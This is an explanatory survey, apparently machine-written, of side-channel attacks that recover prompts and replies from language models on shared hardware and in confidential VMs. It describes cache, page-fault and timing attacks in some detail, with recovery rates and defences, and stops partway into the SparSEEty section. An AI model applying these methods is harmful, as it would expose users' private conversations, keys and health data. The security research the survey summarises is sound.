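# Combined hardware, operating-system and software defences against microarchitectural attacks on language models

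## What can leak when a language model runs on shared hardware?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it. While it runs, it shares the processor and memory with every other program on the machine. A processor's internal machinery, such as its caches, predictors and prefetchers, is called its microarchitecture. Programs share this machinery but do not see it directly. If a model's use of it depends on the text, another program can sometimes measure the after-effects and infer the words. Such an unintended signal is called a side channel. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups used side channels to reconstruct prompts and replies from language models on laptops, desktops and servers.

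### One prompt, step by step

A language model computes with numbers, so a program called the tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number. In an example from *TDXRay*, by Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, the prompt "Hello World" is split into "Hello", which becomes 9,259, and " World", with its leading space, which becomes 4,109. The tokenizer usually runs on the CPU, the machine's general-purpose processor.

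Next, the program fetches rows 9,259 and 4,109 from the embedding table, which holds one vector (a long list of numbers) for each token. Researchers disagree about whether this lookup happens on the CPU or on the GPU, the accelerator that does most of the arithmetic. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Said*, attacked ten programs for running models locally, all at default settings. In nine of them, the lookup stayed on the CPU even when a GPU ran the rest of the model, so it still leaked through the CPU's caches. The exception, HuggingFace Transformers, did the lookup on the GPU. Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026), in *Detokenization Leaks*, write that the table sits on the GPU whenever the whole model fits there. Gao and colleagues tested where the lookup happens, so their account is probably more reliable, at least for software from early 2025.

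The vectors then pass through the model's layers in two phases. Prefill processes the whole prompt at once and produces the first token of the reply. Decode produces the rest one token at a time. Each new token goes back through the embedding table, so a leak there exposes the reply as well as the prompt. To avoid repeating work, the program stores intermediate results of attention (the operation that relates each token to earlier ones) in a KV cache. The KV cache is a region of ordinary or GPU memory, not a processor cache, and has leaks of its own.

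The model outputs each reply token as a number. The detokenizer, which also runs on the CPU, looks up the matching string, and the program immediately streams it to the user.

| Step | Where it usually runs | What depends on the text |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | CPU | Which table entries it reads |
| Embedding table | CPU in many local programs, otherwise GPU | Which row it reads |
| Prefill and decode | GPU, or CPU on machines without one | Little in a dense model; which parts run in a sparse one |
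| Detokenizer | CPU | Which string it reads, in the order of the reply |
| Streamed reply | CPU and network | Length and timing of the pieces |

### Caches, pages and threads

Main memory is slow, so processors keep recently used data in small, fast caches. Cache attacks exploit the difference in read time. In *Spill The Beans*, Adiletta and Sunar (2025) measured about 100 processor cycles for a read from the cache and about 370 for one from main memory.

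On typical CPUs, each core has its own L1 and L2 caches, and all cores share a larger last-level cache. Data moves in lines, usually of 64 bytes. Each line can go into only one group of places, called a set, and the number of places in a set is called the number of ways. The laptop that Weiss and colleagues used has a 32 KB L1 cache with 8 ways, so it holds 512 lines in 64 sets. Their desktop has a 48 KB L1 cache with 12 ways, also in 64 sets.

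Sixty-four is a small number next to a vocabulary. If the detokenizer's table begins at a page boundary and each entry takes up *E* bytes, the entry for token number *r* falls in L1 set

⌊((*r* × *E*) mod 4096) / 64⌋.

If each entry is 32 bytes, for example, "Hello" (9,259) lands in set 21 and " World" (4,109) in set 6. A vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, the size that Google's Gemma 3 uses, puts about 4,096 tokens in every set, so an attacker who sees activity in set 21 can narrow down the token but not identify it.

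Many processors also use simultaneous multithreading (SMT), which runs two threads on one core at the same time. The two threads share the core's L1 cache, so an attacker running on one thread can observe the other in much more detail than an attacker on another core could.

The operating system allocates memory in pages, usually of 4 KB, and keeps page tables that translate each program's own addresses into physical ones. Two programs' tables can point to the same physical page. This is normal for library code, where one copy in memory serves every program that uses the library. It also happens when two programs open the same model file through memory mapping, which reads a file without copying it. Page deduplication, an optional feature that merges identical pages to save space, creates further sharing. A virtual machine adds a second translation, from what the guest treats as physical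 memory to actual physical memory, and on most systems the host controls it. If the host blocks a page, it receives a notification, called a page fault, when the guest touches that page. Spying on a guest this way is called a page-fault channel.

### Flush+Reload and Prime+Probe

Flush+Reload needs a memory line that attacker and victim share. The attacker removes the line from the cache, waits, and then times a read of it. A fast read means the victim used the line in the meantime. According to teaching slides from TU Graz (2025), the attack is precise down to a single line, but it also needs a flush instruction, which some environments, such as JavaScript, do not offer.

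Prime+Probe works without shared memory. The attacker fills a cache set with its own data, lets the victim run, and then times reads of that data. A slow read means that something, most likely the victim, pushed the data out of the cache. The attacker learns which set the victim used, but not which of the many addresses that map to that set. Other programs on the core also add noise to the measurement.

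Weiss and colleagues used Flush+Reload on the tokenizer library's shared code to learn when the detokenizer ran, and Prime+Probe to learn roughly where in memory it read. The detokenizer's data was never shared with the attacker, so a rule against sharing model data would not have helped.

### The precedent: AES

Cryptographers met this problem twenty years ago with AES, the standard cipher for disks and network traffic. Fast AES software used precomputed lookup tables. In the first round of encryption, the program combines a byte of the message with a byte of the secret key and reads a table at the resulting position. An attacker who knows the message byte and learns the position can therefore calculate the key byte. The cache reveals only part of the position, because one 64-byte line holds sixteen four-byte entries, but the attacker can work out the rest from many encryptions. Osvik, Shamir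 and Tromer (2005), in *Cache attacks and countermeasures*, recovered the full key of an encrypted Linux disk partition after 800 writes, which took 65 milliseconds. In the journal version, *Efficient Cache Attacks on AES, and Countermeasures*, Tromer, Osvik and Shamir (2010) stress that the attacking process needs no special privileges.

OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, now disables its table-based AES by default, but processors can still leak key data when they run it. Hornetz and colleagues re-enabled the code inside a protected virtual machine on a recent Intel server chip, and their best probes partly recovered the first key byte in all 1,000 runs.

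A language model is in some ways an easier target than a cipher. The row number in an embedding lookup is the token ID, with no key mixed in, so a single clean observation can reveal a word. In other ways the model is harder to attack, because it usually generates a reply only once, and the attacker cannot average away the noise as they could with a cipher that uses the same key thousands of times. But language is predictable, and attackers train a second language model to fill gaps and choose between candidates, so they don't need a perfect trace.

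### Why lookups leak and dense arithmetic mostly does not

Most of a model's work is matrix multiplication. In a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, the program reads the same weights in the same order whatever the prompt says. The prompt's content changes only the numbers being multiplied, so someone who sees only memory addresses learns little beyond how much text was processed.

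A tokenizer's memory lookups can reveal the prompt. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the common byte-pair method handles the piece "_BPE", where the underscore stands for a space. The method starts from single characters and looks up each neighbouring pair in a merge table: "_" with "B", "B" with "P", and "P" with "E". It merges the best-ranked pair and repeats the lookups. If the next round involves "_B", then "_" and "B" have just merged. Because the procedure is deterministic, an attacker who observes the addresses accessed and knows which entry each one holds can replay it and recover the tokens without reading the prompt. Randomizing the table's layout at start-up does not prevent this, because the layout then stays fixed while the program runs.

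Skipped computation can leak information about a prompt, just as a lookup can. Mixture-of-experts models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V2 Lite uses 6 of 64 experts per layer for each token, which cuts computation by 85 percent according to Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) in *MoEcho*. They directly recorded how many prompt tokens each expert received for prompts about different illnesses. The counts showed a statistically significant difference for 353 of the model's 1,664 experts between the common cold and haemophilia, but for only 85 between liver cancer and colon cancer, which suggests that closer topics are harder to tell apart.

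Some serving programs also skip work inside dense models. Many of a model's artificial neurons output zero for a given token, so a program can save time by not reading the weights that those zeros would multiply. Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *SparSEEty* that this makes the weights act like a lookup table indexed by the set of active neurons. In Llama-2-7b, the relevant weights of one neuron occupy 8 KB, or two whole pages, so an observer who can see only which pages are read can still tell whether that neuron was active. Observing 100 well-chosen neurons in the first layer was enough to identify most tokens.

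Arithmetic that uses fixed memory addresses can still leak information through electromagnetic emissions. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) traces token-dependent emissions to the model's final matrix multiplication, which scores every possible next token. The values passing through the circuits vary even though the addresses stay the same.

### Five attackers

How much of this anyone can exploit depends on where they stand.

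An unprivileged program on the same machine, which might be a desktop app or an editor plug-in, has only an ordinary user's rights. Gao and colleagues assume a program that can read the model file and flush cache lines, and that never sends the model a request. Weiss and colleagues assume one that needs no access to model data but has to run on the victim's SMT sibling. It also has to send its own prompts beforehand to learn which trace goes with which token, a step called profiling. Blocking other programs from reading the model file would stop the first attack but not the second.

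The attacker may be another tenant who rents a virtual machine on the same server as the victim's. This attacker shares the hardware but normally not files or libraries. Ding and colleagues include such a tenant among their attackers, but their CPU channels require the attacker to share a core and a copy of the model library with the victim. A careful cloud provider can prevent both, so results from the single-machine setting do not automatically apply to the cloud.

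A hostile host is the operator of the server, or an intruder who controls its hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. Customers can defend against this attacker with a trusted execution environment (TEE), hardware that encrypts and isolates a workload so that the operator cannot read its memory. But the host still schedules the protected virtual machine and manages its memory pages, so it can interrupt the victim at a chosen moment and check the cache before other activity obscures the victim's traces.

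Another customer of the same model service can attack it without running a program on the server, by sending requests and timing the answers, in particular the time to first token (TTFT), the delay before a reply begins. Adiletta and Sunar summarize earlier work that used such delays to detect that the KV cache already held part of somebody else's prompt. Processor defences do not prevent this, because the attacker measures only the response times of ordinary requests.

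Finally, someone with physical access to the server can attach instruments to it. CyberInsider reported that in the TEE.fail attack, researchers with physical access and full administrator rights built a memory-bus probe and used it against Intel and AMD servers with TEEs switched on. Hornetz and colleagues exclude physical access from their threat model, while Lee and colleagues include it, so "secure against the host" can mean different things in different papers.

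### Three families of defence

The first family of defences is isolation, which removes the resources that attacker and victim share. Examples are turning off page deduplication, dividing the cache between programs, and keeping different users' programs off the same core. The signal may still exist, but the attacker has nowhere to measure it from.

An oblivious program's observable memory accesses do not depend on the secret, so they reveal nothing about it. An embedding lookup can be made oblivious by multiplying the whole table by a vector that contains a single one and otherwise zeros. This gives the same result as the lookup, which programmers use only to save time. The full multiplication reads every row for every token, so the addresses do not reveal which token was looked up. However, with a vocabulary the size of Llama 3's, it reads about 128,000 rows to use one. Much of the research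 on oblivious methods tries to provide the same protection with less overhead.

Obfuscation keeps the text-dependent access but tries to hide it with noise, decoys or shuffling. Adiletta and Sunar suggest reading random embedding rows that the model does not need. Weiss and colleagues consider reshuffling the detokenizer's table while the program runs, but warn that an attacker can profile it again after each shuffle. Obfuscation is adaptive if its amount or layout changes in response to time, workload or a suspected attack.

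In the conclusion of their May 2025 paper, Adiletta and Sunar called for combining hardware-software co-design, isolation and adaptive obfuscation. They did not build or test this combination, and their advice on the individual parts is not quite settled. In the conclusion, they call turning off page deduplication "likely necessary" in multi-tenant settings, but in the section on countermeasures they write that the loss of performance is generally a reason not to do it.

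They also leave "co-design" undefined. A workable definition is a set of measures in which each layer relies on a stated property of another, which excludes a cache partition and random noise that are simply installed side by side. Lee and colleagues' oblivious tokenizer is an example of co-design. It hides the tokenizer's table accesses on the CPU, and relies on the GPU's TEE to hide GPU memory accesses from the host and on encryption to protect traffic between the two processors. If either property fails, it is clear which part of the protection is lost.

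Stating the properties matters because vendors and programmers can each assume that the other has dealt with a leak. In its security announcement *TDXRay* (2026), Intel replied to Hornetz and colleagues that software inside the TEE can mitigate such attacks if it follows Intel's guidance on side channels. On this view, Intel's hardware protects the contents of memory, and programmers are responsible for the pattern of accesses. Hornetz and colleagues object that application developers lack practical tools even to assess such leaks. The attack by Jo and colleagues shows how easily a leak can remain. They assumed a TEE, an encrypted connection to the user and an embedding step that no longer leaked, but they still recovered the text because the serving program skipped inactive neurons to save time.

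## How much text have attackers recovered on ordinary computers?

On laptops and desktops, researchers have recovered some replies almost word for word, but little more than the topic of others. How much they recover depends mainly on whether the attacker can tell exactly which line of memory the model read, or only the rough location. In every experiment described here, the attacker is a program running on the same machine without administrator rights. It doesn't use the measuring equipment required for electromagnetic attacks like the one in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*.

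The percentages are hard to compare because researchers score their reconstructions in different ways. Levenshtein similarity measures how closely the spelling matches. It is 100 percent for identical texts and falls with each character that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other. To compute cosine similarity, which compares meaning, a separate model turns each text into a vector, and the score is higher the closer the two vectors are to pointing the same way. An attack success rate is the share of reconstructions that pass a test chosen by each research group.

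### Reading exact rows of the embedding table

Gao and colleagues obtained the most complete reconstructions. Their program shared the model file with the victim and used Flush+Reload to watch one address in it for every token in the vocabulary. A hit reveals a token, but the raw record includes tokens the model never used and misses some that it did. The prompt's tokens also appear out of order, because the model looks them all up at nearly the same moment during prefill.

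Gao and colleagues used the timing of decode to correct the errors. One of their test models produced about 100 tokens per second at a steady pace, so a gap of twice the usual length suggests a missed token, and a hit between two expected tokens is probably noise. They trained a language model on simulated traces to make these corrections, so they never had to profile the victim. Another language model put the prompt's tokens back in order, using the recovered reply as a guide because replies often repeat the question.

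The researchers tested five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters, running in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally. Recovered replies had an average Levenshtein similarity of 94.8 percent to the originals and an average cosine similarity of 98.7 percent. For prompts, the averages were 82.7 and 98.0 percent. The paper's abstract swaps the two cosine scores. The recovered prompts included strings that were not in the training data, such as "freddy krueger", so this attack can expose names as well as topics.

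The average score for prompts mostly reflects short ones, since prompts averaged 24 tokens and nearly half came from a set of brief factual questions. On reading-comprehension prompts of about 180 to 210 tokens, Levenshtein similarity was 32 to 34 percent, probably because the tokens were scrambled. Ten different tokens can be arranged in 3.6 million orders, and longer prompts have far more. Cosine similarity on these long prompts still exceeded 92 percent.

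The language model could guess much of a prompt's meaning from the recovered reply, so the high cosine similarity for prompts doesn't show that the cache leaked them. When Gao and colleagues withheld the prompt's cache data and had the model guess from the reply alone, cosine similarity fell only from 96.9 to 91.5 percent, while Levenshtein similarity fell from 76.2 to 55.2 percent. The guesses still succeeded 95.8 percent of the time by their test, which required a cosine similarity above 77 percent. They had set this threshold with a survey of 100 people, who judged whether reconstructions captured the private content of a sentence. Levenshtein similarity is therefore more informative for prompts. Replies were recovered mostly from the trace itself, since removing the correcting language model lowered their Levenshtein similarity by only about 10 points.

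The test across ten programs for running models used a much smaller benchmark of 20 samples. Cosine similarity for replies ranged from 88.6 to 99.7 percent wherever the attack worked. The attack also worked on Windows 11 and with Debian in a Docker container. Recent Intel processors have a prefetcher that follows lists of addresses and loads the data in advance, which at first interfered with the attack by causing more than five million false hits per second. Gao and colleagues found a way around it, so users can't rely on this prefetcher for protection.

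Adiletta and Sunar also applied Flush+Reload to embedding rows, but they watched only about 200 tokens at a time. A running model constantly pushes data out of the cache, so a program that cycles through a thousand tokens returns to each one too late to find its row still there. Watching only five tokens catches those reliably but misses nearly everything else. About 200 was the best compromise on their machine. Gao and colleagues covered a whole vocabulary, probably by dividing it among parallel threads.

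A small watch list works best on text made from few distinct tokens. Adiletta and Sunar's main target was an API key, a secret string that identifies a program to an online service. In their scenario, a user pastes the key into a prompt and asks Llama to write a script containing it. The key is 32 random hexadecimal digits, which the tokenizer cuts into short pieces, and the 250 most common pieces make up 86 percent of an average key. In the experiments, the attack recovered 80 to 90 percent of the key on average from a single appearance. Recovering all of it took 18 appearances with 200 watched tokens and 9 with 400.

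An attacker who recovers most of a key may be able to guess the rest. If three of the 32 hexadecimal digits are missing and the attacker knows which ones, 4,096 possibilities remain. If six are missing, about 17 million remain. The attacker could try them all unless the service limits the number of attempts.

Adiletta and Sunar recovered up to about 40 percent of the tokens in plain English text in one pass. They took their watch list from the most frequent words in film dialogue, mostly words like "and", "the" and "to", so recovering 40 percent of the tokens exposes much less than 40 percent of the content. They didn't use a language model to fill the gaps, but they suggest doing so as an improvement.

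### How context makes up for a vague signal

Prime+Probe gives the attacker much less information, because it reveals only which cache set the victim used. In the earlier example of a detokenizer's table with 32-byte entries, the entry for token 366 begins 366 × 32 = 11,712 bytes into the table. Dividing by the page size, 4,096, leaves a remainder of 3,520, and 3,520 / 64 = 55, so the lookup falls in set 55. Lookups of tokens 367, 494, 495, 622 and many others fall in the same set.

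Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so each of the 64 sets holds about 2,000 of them. Identifying one token takes about 17 bits of information, because 2^17 is 131,072. Identifying the set takes 6 bits, so an attacker who reads the set perfectly still lacks about 11 bits.

Context can supply much of the rest. If the words recovered so far leave 30 plausible candidates for the next token, scattered at random over the 64 sets, the chance that none of the 29 wrong candidates shares a set with the right one is (63/64)²⁹, or about 63 percent. In those cases the set would identify the token, and later words would resolve many of the others. Without context, the same reading would leave the attacker with 2,000 candidates.

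Weiss and colleagues trained a classifier to identify a token from a single trace, but it was right less than 1 percent of the time. They then sorted tokens with similar traces into 64 groups. New traces were assigned to the right group about 75 percent of the time, and a language model learned to translate sequences of group numbers into text, 32 tokens at a time.

Weiss and colleagues also tested how much the language model could recover without information from the cache. They put all tokens into a single group, which left the model with little more than the number of tokens, and its success rate fell to nearly zero. The success rate was highest with 48 to 64 groups. An attacker could recover little from the traces or the language model alone, but could often recover the gist of a reply by combining them. A defence that only weakens the signal must therefore weaken it far beyond the point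 where single tokens become unreadable.

### What the detokenizer attack recovered

Weiss and colleagues tried the attack on a laptop and a desktop, with two tokenizer libraries and two models. The table gives their success rates for three kinds of text. Each range covers the four combinations of machine and library.

| Text | Model | First 32 tokens | Whole reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Phi-3-mini | 55–62% | 84–87% |
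| General chat | Llama 3 | 26–45% | 57–75% |
| Medical advice | Phi-3-mini | 64–85% | 90–93% |
| Medical advice | Llama 3 | 34–52% | 60–81% |
| Program code | Phi-3-mini | 85–90% | 88–96% |
| Program code | Llama 3 | 50–82% | 49–87% |

Llama 3 was harder to attack than Phi-3-mini. Weiss and colleagues attribute this to its vocabulary, which is four times as large and puts four times as many tokens in each set. Medical replies and code were usually easier to attack than general chat, probably because they are more predictable.

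The test for "success" was lenient. An AI judge, GPT-4.1-mini, compared each reconstruction with the original. For general chat, it was told to accept any reconstruction that captured the topic, intent, structure, style or key points, even if it was partial or noisy. The judge accepted a sentence about cyanobacteria and fungi as a reconstruction of one about fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome, apparently because both went on to say that the two "share some common symptoms". It also accepted a reconstruction that replaced Yale's medical school with Ohio State's. Whole replies usually scored higher than openings, perhaps because a longer text gives the judge more chances to find a match.

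Exact recovery was much rarer. For chat and medical text, the attack recovered fewer than 1 percent of whole replies without an error. Exact matches were more common for the first 32 tokens, at up to 18 percent of chat replies and 36 percent of medical ones, though the medical figure may be partly due to stock greetings at the start of replies in that dataset. An attacker using this method could often learn what a conversation was about, but couldn't trust a name or a diagnosis in the result. Some reconstructions were more accurate. In one medical reply, the diagnosis was garbled but the names of two recommended drugs were intact.

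Most of these tests were also easier than a real attack. Weiss and colleagues recorded 50 traces for each token separately, then assembled held-out traces into sequences that matched existing texts. They did not record the model generating those texts.

Weiss and colleagues also ran a live test against OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that can manage files and personal tasks, while it ran Phi-3-mini locally. The success rate on the first 32 tokens was 30.12 percent, compared with 61.55 percent in the matching laboratory setting. Average cosine similarity fell from about 72 to 42 percent. They attribute the drop to variable timing and imperfect alignment between traces and tokens.

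The attack also succeeded less often on newer hardware. On a 13th-generation Intel laptop chip, it succeeded on 38.40 percent of chat openings from Phi-3-mini and 31.97 percent from Llama 3, compared with 61.55 and 44.52 percent on the older desktop. Prefetchers may be responsible, since they add their own cache accesses. Weiss and colleagues report no live test on the newer chip, but its success rate might well be below 30 percent.

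### What each attack assumes

Weiss and colleagues argue that their attack matters despite its lower accuracy because it works under more common conditions. The next table is based on their comparison of assumptions, with an added column showing whether the attacker must send prompts to the model beforehand.

| Attack | Location of model data | What attacker and victim share | Needs the same core (SMT)? | Needs its own prompts? |
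|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Embedding table on the CPU | Model data | No | No |
| Adiletta and Sunar | Embedding table in CPU memory | Model data | No | No |
| Weiss and colleagues | Anywhere | Library code only | Yes | Yes |

Their original table also lists attacks on mixture-of-experts models, which depend on that architecture.

Gao and colleagues' attack worked on programs at their default settings, so Weiss and colleagues' label for the sharing of model data, "special", seems too strong. They call the sharing of library code "standard". Weiss and colleagues also write that Adiletta and Sunar's attack needs a non-default memory configuration on Nvidia GPUs, but Adiletta and Sunar only suspected that unified memory, which the CPU and GPU can both use, made their attack possible. Unified memory may have been irrelevant, because they used llama.cpp, which Gao and colleagues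 found does its embedding lookups on the CPU anyway.

Because the attacks rely on different assumptions, no single setting stops all three. Turning off memory mapping blocks both embedding attacks unless page deduplication merges the copies again, but it slows loading and uses more memory, and the detokenizer still leaks. Turning off SMT slows many workloads but blocks the attack by Weiss and colleagues, who tried the last-level cache that all cores share and found it too large and slow to search. An attacker on another core can still watch embedding rows when SMT is off.

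Moving the embedding table to a separate graphics card hides its lookups from attacks on the CPU's caches. Moving it to the GPU may not help on chips where the CPU and GPU share a cache. *SLAC* (Xu, Roy and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on Apple's M1, whose CPU and GPU share a system-level cache. The attack program ran on the CPU without special privileges and shared no memory with the victim, but it could still detect which sets of that cache the GPU used. It recovered up to 94.8 percent of keywords in prompts and up to 88.9 percent of the tokens in replies.

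The number of cache sets helps explain why Prime+Probe did so well there. The M1's shared cache uses 12 bits to choose a set, so it has 4,096 sets instead of 64. Xu and colleagues attacked two models, TinyLlama and GPT-2 Medium. TinyLlama has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, or about 8 per set if they are evenly spread. Both models are tiny by current standards, and a larger model would move far more data through the same cache, so these results may not carry over to the models that people now run on their Macs.

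### Images leak through their shape

Some local models accept images as well as text, and they can leak information before they generate any text. Older vision-language models resized every image to the same small square, so every image took about the same amount of computation. Many newer ones preserve more detail by cutting the image into a grid of patches and adding one reduced view of the whole image. If the grid has *m* columns and *n* rows, the model processes (*m* × *n*) + 1 patches. A portrait image with a 1 × 2 grid produces three patches, and a square image with a 2 × 2 grid produces five.

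Hadad and Guri (2026), in *Shape and Substance*, measured how processing time varies with image shape. On an Intel desktop processor, the model LLaVA-NeXT took about 48 seconds to process a portrait or landscape image and about 110 seconds for a square one. The two sets of times did not overlap, so an attacker could separate square from rectangular images without error just by watching how long the processor stayed busy. Qwen2-VL, from a different developer, took about 60 percent longer on square images. LLaVA v1.5, which resizes every image to the same square, took nearly the same time for all shapes.

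Hadad and Guri also tried to infer the type of image. Linux can let ordinary programs read hardware counters, including one for misses in the last-level cache. Among square images of equal size, synthetic X-rays caused about 17.9 billion misses, documents 17.6 billion and random noise 16.9 billion. A simple classifier that combined run time with cache misses assigned images to four categories with 84 percent accuracy. The categories were portrait medical reports, portrait chest X-rays, square images of encrypted data and square technical drawings.

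Because each category had a fixed shape, run time alone narrowed the choice to two, and guessing between them would have been right half the time. The cache counts raised accuracy from about 50 to 84 percent. All the images were synthetic, and Hadad and Guri loosened the limits on the counters while collecting the data, though the attack is meant to work with common default settings. On an AMD processor with a 64 MB last-level cache, compared with 30 MB on the Intel one, the difference in cache misses disappeared, but the difference in run time remained, at 29 seconds against 18.

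The attacker's program in this scenario also runs under the same user account as the victim. On an ordinary Linux desktop, it could often open the user's image files directly, so the side channel matters mainly when the program can't open the images, for example because a sandbox blocks access to the files.

The leak through run time is easy to close by always processing five patches, but a portrait image would then take as long as a square one, an increase of about 126 percent on the Intel machine. Hadad and Guri suggest a privacy mode that needs less computation but loses detail, because it goes back to resizing every image to one fixed square. Restricting access to the hardware counters would block the measurements of content, but not of run time.

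### Use outside research

Gao and colleagues, Adiletta and Sunar, Weiss and colleagues, and Hadad and Guri all worked on machines they controlled, with public datasets, test prompts or synthetic images. The OpenClaw experiment also used prompts from a public dataset. None reports an attack on real users. Gao and colleagues notified the developers of the affected programs, and Weiss and colleagues notified HuggingFace and the maintainers of llama.cpp. Adiletta and Sunar wrote that they planned to inform Intel and Nvidia.

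The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. A program like the one Gao and colleagues used only reads a file it is allowed to open, and ordinary system logs would not show that it had recovered a conversation.

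## What does confidential computing leave exposed?

A cloud operator's administrators control the hypervisor, so they can normally read a customer's prompts directly from memory without needing a side channel. Confidential computing removes this direct access by running the customer's workload inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The operator still schedules the workload and supplies its memory and disk. In 2026, two research groups used that remaining control to recover prompts from protected virtual machines, often word for word.

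### What the hardware protects

Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP each protect a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine (CVM), so customers can run ordinary software in it. Hornetz and colleagues describe how TDX protects a CVM's data. Each CVM has its own temporary encryption key, which stays in the processor's memory controller. Data is encrypted in main memory and unencrypted inside the processor. If the host tries to read the CVM's memory, it gets only zeros. If the host overwrites that memory, the CVM gets an error the next time it uses the overwritten data.

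In TDX, a program signed by Intel, called the TDX module, manages the page table that maps the CVM's memory to physical memory, and the host must request changes from it. AMD's SEV-SNP leaves the table under the hypervisor's control but blocks attacks in which the hypervisor secretly remaps pages.

Customers also need to check that they are connected to a CVM before sending it any secrets. They do this through attestation, in which the hardware produces a signed report on what is running and the customer checks the signature. Attestation can show that the expected software is running on genuine hardware, but not whether that software leaks information through its memory accesses.

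A GPU TEE extends the protection to the accelerator. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, an NVIDIA white paper, explains that the GPU cannot read the CVM's protected pages, so the CVM encrypts its data and places it in an unprotected area called the bounce buffer. The GPU copies the data from there and decrypts it. The encryption changes with every message, so identical messages look different to an observer. In confidential mode, the GPU also turns off its performance counters, which could serve as a side channel, and limits remote management tools to basic information about the card's health. Each GPU proves its identity during attestation with a private key burned into it at the factory.

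GPU encryption varies by generation. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confidential LLM Inference* that the H100 does not encrypt its own memory. Lee and colleagues treat that memory as trusted because it sits inside the GPU package, so the lack of encryption matters mainly when attackers have physical access. For servers with eight H100 or H200 GPUs, NVIDIA offers a mode that places all eight in one CVM but leaves the links between them unencrypted to improve speed. NVIDIA encrypts those links on the newer Blackwell B200 and B300. Chrapek and colleagues write that Blackwell also encrypts GPU memory, but they had no Blackwell system to test.

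Outsiders have trouble checking claims about confidential computing. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieces together how the system works from scattered sources and experiments, because only the GPU's kernel module is open source.

### What a hostile host still sees

Encryption hides the contents of memory, but the host can still observe much of what the CVM does with that memory. The table combines the signals that Hornetz et al. and Jo et al. describe.

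| Signal | What the host learns | Why the host can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Page accesses | Which pages the CVM touches, and in what order | It can block a page and gets a fault when the CVM touches it |
| Page allocation | When and where the CVM starts using new memory | It supplies the memory |
| Disk requests | Which parts of the disk the CVM reads | It supplies the disk |
| Cache activity | Which 64-byte lines the CVM used | Host and CVM share the processor's caches |
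| Ciphertext | Whether an encrypted value changes or repeats | Some designs let it read encrypted memory |

Hosts have legitimate reasons to block pages, for example when they move a running CVM to another server. But Hornetz and colleagues found that TDX offers no way to turn page blocking off, even for a CVM that never moves.

Ciphertext leaks information because server TEEs encrypt memory deterministically. Writing the same value to the same address again produces the same ciphertext, so an observer can recognize the repeated value without decrypting it. Jo and colleagues cite earlier work that used ciphertext changes to infer part of a prompt. TDX blocks software attackers by returning zeros when they try to read the ciphertext. On AMD's Zen 5 server processors, a feature called ciphertext hiding likewise stops a malicious hypervisor from reading the encrypted state.

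A host can get a still more detailed view by single-stepping a CVM, which means interrupting it after every instruction. Intel strengthened its defence against this in version 1.5.06 of the TDX module, which stopped all the single-stepping attacks known at the time. *TDXploit* then exploited a flaw in that defence to single-step programs with over 99.99 percent accuracy, which was higher than without the defence. Repairing the flaw would not stop the two attacks on language models described next, because neither uses single-stepping.

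### TDXRay: prompts from the tokenizer

Hornetz and colleagues built TDXRay, a tool that combines page faults with cache measurements. The faults reveal which page the CVM touched, and the cache measurements reveal which of that page's 64 lines it used. They tested the underlying signals on three generations of Intel server processors, then attacked the llama.cpp tokenizer running inside a TDX virtual machine, using small versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3.

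This tokenizer keeps its vocabulary in a hash table. A public formula assigns every string to a numbered bucket, and the program reads the entries in that bucket until it finds the right one. In one example, the program looks for " World" in bucket 3,642 and reads " Gener" and "thereum" before finding it. An observer who knows where each entry lies can see where the search stops.

Llama 3.2's table has 128,256 entries spread over 2,175 pages, so an attacker who knows only the page is left with about 59 candidates. Knowing the cache line reduces these to one or a few. If a few remain, the bucket can often identify the right one, because entries that share a line usually belong to different buckets.

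The host must first send its own prompts to learn where the entries lie. For Llama 3.2, this took about six hours and worked almost perfectly, and the result stays valid until the program restarts. The host needs to know the model's vocabulary but not its weights. A company that privately fine-tunes a public model usually keeps the standard vocabulary, so secret weights would not protect its users.

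In the main experiment, Hornetz and colleagues assumed that this preparation had already succeeded. The CVM processed each of 500 one-sentence questions once. Average Levenshtein similarity between the recovered and original prompts was 91.5 percent for Llama 3.2 and 94.2 percent for Gemma 3. The attack recovered 287 prompts perfectly with Llama 3.2 and 316 with Gemma 3. Similarity fell below 50 percent for 26 prompts with Llama 3.2 and 14 with Gemma 3.

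The researchers used GPT-5 nano to help produce these scores. It picked the prompt out of the raw output, which included many fragments that the tokenizer tries but doesn't keep as final tokens. In a second test, with 500 invented user profiles, they did not use a language model to process the output. The attack still recovered complete credit card details, including the expiry date and security code, from 79.2 percent of profiles with Llama 3.2 and 93.6 percent with Gemma 3. It recovered US Social Security numbers from 90.8 and 99.8 percent, respectively. A language model could not have guessed these numbers from context, so this test is stronger evidence that the memory accesses themselves revealed the text.

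These scores are higher than those of Gao and colleagues for prompts on ordinary computers, though the two groups used different prompts. The host has an advantage over an unprivileged program because it can pause the CVM each time the CVM touches a blocked page. The tokenizer looks up the pieces of the prompt in sequence, so the host also learns their order, which Gao and colleagues had to reconstruct.

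Running the model on a confidential GPU would not stop the attack, because the tokenizer would still run on the CPU. Users would be unlikely to notice the attack, since tokenizing a test prompt during it took an average of 62 milliseconds with Llama 3.2 and 346 milliseconds with Gemma 3.

The test CVM had a single virtual core and ran a program written for the experiment, so the results don't show how well the attack would work on a busy commercial server that tokenizes many users' prompts at once. Lee and colleagues' oblivious tokenizer would remove the leak and add almost no delay for long prompts.

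### SparSEEty: text from skipped neurons

Even with a safe tokenizer, the model itself can leak if the serving program skips inactive neurons. SparSEEty, the attack by Jo and colleagues, exploits this shortcut. In their scenario, a customer runs a model on CPUs in a private CVM. The attacker controls the host and knows the weights of the underlying public model, but cannot send the model prompts.

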